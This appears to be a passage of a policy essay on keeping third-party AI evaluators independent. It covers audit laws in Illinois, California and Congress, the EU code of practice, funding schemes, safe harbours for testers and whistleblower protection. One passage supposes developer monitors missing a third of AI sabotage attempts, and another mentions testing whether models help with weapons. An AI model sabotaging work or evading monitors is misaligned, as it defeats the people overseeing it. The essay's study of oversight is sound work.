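An evaluator with serious or unresolved concerns would go first to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and as a last resort to a government body. Charnock and colleagues accept that the government route may be difficult to arrange while embedding is voluntary. Without it, evaluators can complain about the company only to people who help run it.

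The paper also considers an "exit clause", which would let a developer block the findings but would still require disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. Readers who learn that a company blocked a report will suspect bad news, so a company with only mildly embarrassing findings would do better to publish them. An exit clause is therefore less harmful than a secret approval right. But if companies routinely block reports and cite confidentiality, readers can infer nothing from any one case, and the incentive to publish disappears. Charnock and colleagues ultimately want a guarantee that developers can't block findings, which is the better rule.

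### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on how the companies should police themselves. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that chose a friendly auditor or shut out a critical one would face embarrassment at most.

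Kalkar and colleagues think the accord risks devaluing independent verification, and they compare it to the way banks shopped for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is fair if companies can choose among many auditors and nobody hears about the ones they rejected. But the accord may improve on what some companies did before. In 2025 xAI had no outside testing before release, so even an auditor it picked itself would be an improvement. The accord also gives journalists and legislators a specific promise to ask about.

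### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York also have laws on the most advanced AI developers, but neither state requires such audits. The Illinois requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

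In Illinois, the developer appoints and pays the auditor. The auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. These rules ban the crudest conflicts of interest, but the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract, as auditors did under the system that Gujarat abandoned.

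Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments made large developers pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law. Illinois could have set higher fees, used them to pay auditors, and assigned the auditors itself.

The Act does limit the developer's control over the audit and its results. It gives auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need and sets requirements for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The amendments also added protocols to protect proprietary information. How much the public learns will depend on how broadly developers interpret those protocols and whether the state challenges them.

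Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation. The amendments ruled out private lawsuits under the Act, so an auditor that lost a contract for being too strict couldn't use it to sue. The penalty may also be too small to deter developers. If delaying a new model by a week so an auditor could finish would cost a developer $20 million (an invented figure), paying a $3 million penalty would be much cheaper. Repeated violations could cost more, and a public case would also harm the company's reputation.

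Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for compliance. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the test is whether the developer has "substantially complied". Each developer writes its own framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, so one with an undemanding framework could pass by following it. A yearly check on whether companies keep their promises is still useful, because readers can see the promises and judge whether they are weak.

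Skadden adds that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. AI auditors have barely begun to develop such standards, which took accountants decades. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist yet either. Unless that changes by 2028, developers and the auditors they hire will largely decide what a proper audit involves.

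### Licences for evaluators

Some governments are trying to establish who is qualified to evaluate AI before they require evaluations. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", with designations due by 2028. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues point out that SB 813 doesn't require developers to use a designated evaluator.

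A licence helps readers who can't judge an evaluator's competence for themselves. It does little to reduce a developer's leverage over its evaluator, because the developer can still pick the most lenient licensed evaluator and threaten to pick another next year. To prevent this, the state would have to notice the leniency and act on it. A bill in Ohio would at least let the state revoke a licence if an evaluator lost its independence.

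In May 2026, Connecticut passed a pilot scheme for up to five such organisations. A company whose system passes their evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, which SB 813 does not. It also makes a favourable finding more valuable, so companies have more reason to look for an evaluator who will provide one.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an evaluator licensed by the Department of Commerce. It was still a bill in October 2026, three months after its introduction. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also require assessments twice a year and would override some state laws on AI. If it became law in that form and overrode SB 315, the Illinois audits might never begin.

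A federal licence would give evaluators some protection against developers but make them dependent on the government. An administration that wanted American companies to win a race with China might be slow to license an evaluator that kept finding reasons for delay. It could also replace the officials who grant the licences. Fixed terms for those officials and a right of appeal to a court would reduce this danger.

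The rules also have to specify what happens after a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues criticise Anthropic's own proposed bill, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who found that a developer's monitors missed a third of sabotage attempts might not be able to show a risk of that kind. Her report could still alarm customers and investors, but only if they were allowed to read it.

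### The European code

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's July 2025 general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues note that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that could pose systemic risks. The developer appoints those evaluators.

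The commitment has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it can show its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, but the developer makes the initial judgement in each case and has an interest in finding that the exception applies.

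A developer that breaks the code of practice doesn't automatically break the law, but it loses an easy way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access from the developer, and penalise a refusal. It could still come under pressure from member states that want to attract an AI company's investment.

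### Taking the money away from the developer

Under most of these rules, the developer still pays its own evaluator. Four kinds of funding scheme would change that, but each gives someone else leverage over the evaluator.

| Scheme | What it solves | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | One angry developer can't end an evaluator's income | Developers control the pool together and can stop contributing |
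| Compulsory levy | Developers have to keep paying | Whoever sets the levy can cut it |
| Government institute | The evaluator needs no fee from the industry | Politicians control its budget and perhaps its reports |
| Assignment by a third body | Developers can't reward lenient evaluators with more work | Evaluators depend on one body for all their assignments |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled AI Assessment Fund that the leading developers would contribute to. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the developers together and provide the first instalment. The plan could start quickly because it needs no legislation. But the Forum is the developers' association, and if it influenced who received grants, evaluators would have to please the whole industry instead of one company.

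The industry could influence the research without interfering with any report, by paying generously for tests of what models can do, which may impress customers, and very little for tests of how well companies supervise those models. A board with no industry members would help, provided the companies agreed to keep paying after it made a decision they disliked.

Kalkar and colleagues would legally require developers to pay in advance. An administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing it, and a publicly accountable body would approve its fees and budget. If a developer refused access to something the evaluator needed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by refusing access.

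Suppose two of five qualified evaluators are lenient. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can always pick a lenient one. If the administrator instead draws a name at random each time, the chance of getting a lenient evaluator falls to 40% for one assessment and 16% for two in a row.

This plan deals with appointment, payment and access better than any American law passed so far, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the administrator would be part of the body that licenses evaluators. An evaluator that offended this body could lose its licence and all its assignments, whereas an evaluator that offends a developer now can look for work with another. Random selection would help, because it would leave the administrator with few decisions to abuse.

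The other weakness is that the public would see very little. The developer and the oversight body would get the full report, but everyone else would get a short standard statement of the scope, the overall result and the limitations. METR already publishes much more than that about Anthropic, even after redactions. Readers would have to trust the oversight body to notice if an evaluator's conclusion didn't follow from its evidence. A levy could equally fund the kind of detailed public reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend, so the plan could be adopted without this part.

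A government institute doesn't need industry money, and a law could give it a right of access. But ministers who have praised a company's new data centre may not welcome a critical report on its models, and British departments have delayed awkward research when less was at stake. Kalkar and colleagues suggest keeping the body that oversees evaluators outside government, partly to protect it from political changes and partly to avoid public-sector pay limits, since few governments could match METR's salaries.

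State institutes don't always choose their own tests either. For example, Adan and colleagues say the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed.

### Safe harbours for testing

Many useful tests break a developer's ordinary terms of use. To find out whether a model will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, and the developer may then close her account or threaten to sue. In 2024, Longpre and co-authors proposed a two-part "safe harbor" for people who test AI models in good faith. The legal part would protect them from lawsuits, and the technical part from losing their accounts.

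The idea comes from computer security. Charnock and colleagues note that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises organisations to treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and to promise not to take legal action over it. Security researchers also have established procedures for whom to tell about a flaw and when. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a talk in which the researcher Nicholas Carlini said that his own procedure for AI models was simply to write a paper and put it online. It isn't obvious whom he should tell, because a flaw in one developer's model can affect every company that builds on it. Longpre and a partly different group of co-authors addressed flaw reporting in a second paper in 2025.

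The EU's code includes a version of the safe harbour. Developers that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models or publishing the findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse people's data, and must follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts had no such fixed limit. But the code's limit applies to researchers whom the developer has accepted for testing after release, and a developer can ask for longer if publication would seriously increase the risk.

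Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to depend on following established best practices, so that careless testers remain liable. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would go further, giving licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That is more immunity than is needed to protect honest criticism. If an evaluator carelessly left instructions for a dangerous virus on an unprotected server, the people harmed might be unable to sue the evaluator or its staff.

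A safe harbour mostly helps independent researchers who test public models and need only an account. An evaluator such as METR needs unreleased models and private records, so it has much more to fear from a developer choosing a different evaluator next time, which a safe harbour can't prevent.

### Whistleblower protection

An embedded evaluator may learn of a danger that her contract forbids her to publish. Whistleblower laws let some people report such dangers to the authorities without losing their jobs, but most of these laws protect employees. The Illinois law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to send monthly updates to employees who use it. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that covered employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general, and that New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions.

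Unless the Illinois law defines employees unusually broadly, it would not protect a METR employee working at Anthropic's offices if Anthropic responded to a report by ending METR's access, because she works for METR. It might not protect the developer's own staff when they talk to her either, since an evaluator is neither the company's internal process nor the state's hotline. This gap matters after the dismissals at OpenAI. An engineer who told METR about a faulty monitor could have less protection than one who called the attorney general, even if only METR could check the claim.

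The EU's general directive on whistleblowers covers more people, including the self-employed and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it now applies to breaches of the AI Act. It would probably cover a paid evaluator. It is less clear whether an unpaid evaluator counts as a contractor, so METR could be at a disadvantage because it refuses fees.

A contract can partly fill these gaps. Charnock and colleagues recommend exceptions to confidentiality for reports to the authorities, and protection against retaliation by the developer or the evaluator's own employer. Protection from the employer matters because an evaluation organisation that depends on a developer's goodwill might want to silence an employee who is about to endanger that goodwill. They also recommend preserving any "applicable" whistleblowing rights, but that helps only if some law applies. Developers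 object that such clauses expose them to more legal risk, and Charnock and colleagues accept that it may be hard to define what an evaluator may report. Limiting the exception to evidence of serious danger or illegality, and to named authorities, would meet much of that objection.

### The case against strict rules

Strict independence rules could leave too few people to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator needs expertise comparable to that of a senior researcher in the field to judge whether a company's methods for controlling its models will still work on the next generation. Most people with that expertise work for a developer or used to.

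Suppose ten organisations are able to assess leading developers, and each can do two assessments a year, for a total of 20. Six developers each need an assessment every six months, as the FRONTIER AI Act would require, for a total of 12 a year. If a ban on recent industry ties disqualifies six of the organisations, the other four can do only eight, and a third of the required assessments won't happen. Under the European code, a developer that couldn't find a qualified evaluator could release its model anyway.

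A shortage of auditors would make them less dependent on any one client. If the law required every developer to have an audit and few firms could do one, an auditor that lost a client for being too strict would soon find another, and its fees would probably rise. But overworked auditors would have less time for each company, and readers might not notice that the audits had become superficial.

A small pool of evaluators also threatens good evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and have similar ideas about the risks of AI. If strict rules kept out newcomers as well as insiders, the remaining evaluators might be formally independent but still overlook the same things. Licensing could have this effect if applicants needed a large legal department. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest lighter paperwork for small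 organisations and separate licences for different kinds of work, so an expert on AI tutors doesn't have to prove she can also test for cyberattacks.

The argument is stronger against some rules than others. A blanket ban on former employees would exclude many capable people, which is why Charnock and colleagues reject it. Frequent rotation would also exclude capable people while there are few evaluators to rotate. Requiring people who own shares in a developer to sell them or stay off that assessment would sacrifice much less expertise, because their colleagues can do the work. Consortia can also help by combining one organisation's independence with another's expertise.

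The pool of qualified evaluators doesn't shrink when a developer loses its right to approve reports, must give reasons for refusing access, or can no longer choose who assesses it. Such rules on developers might even attract people who now stay away because they don't want to work under a company's veto.
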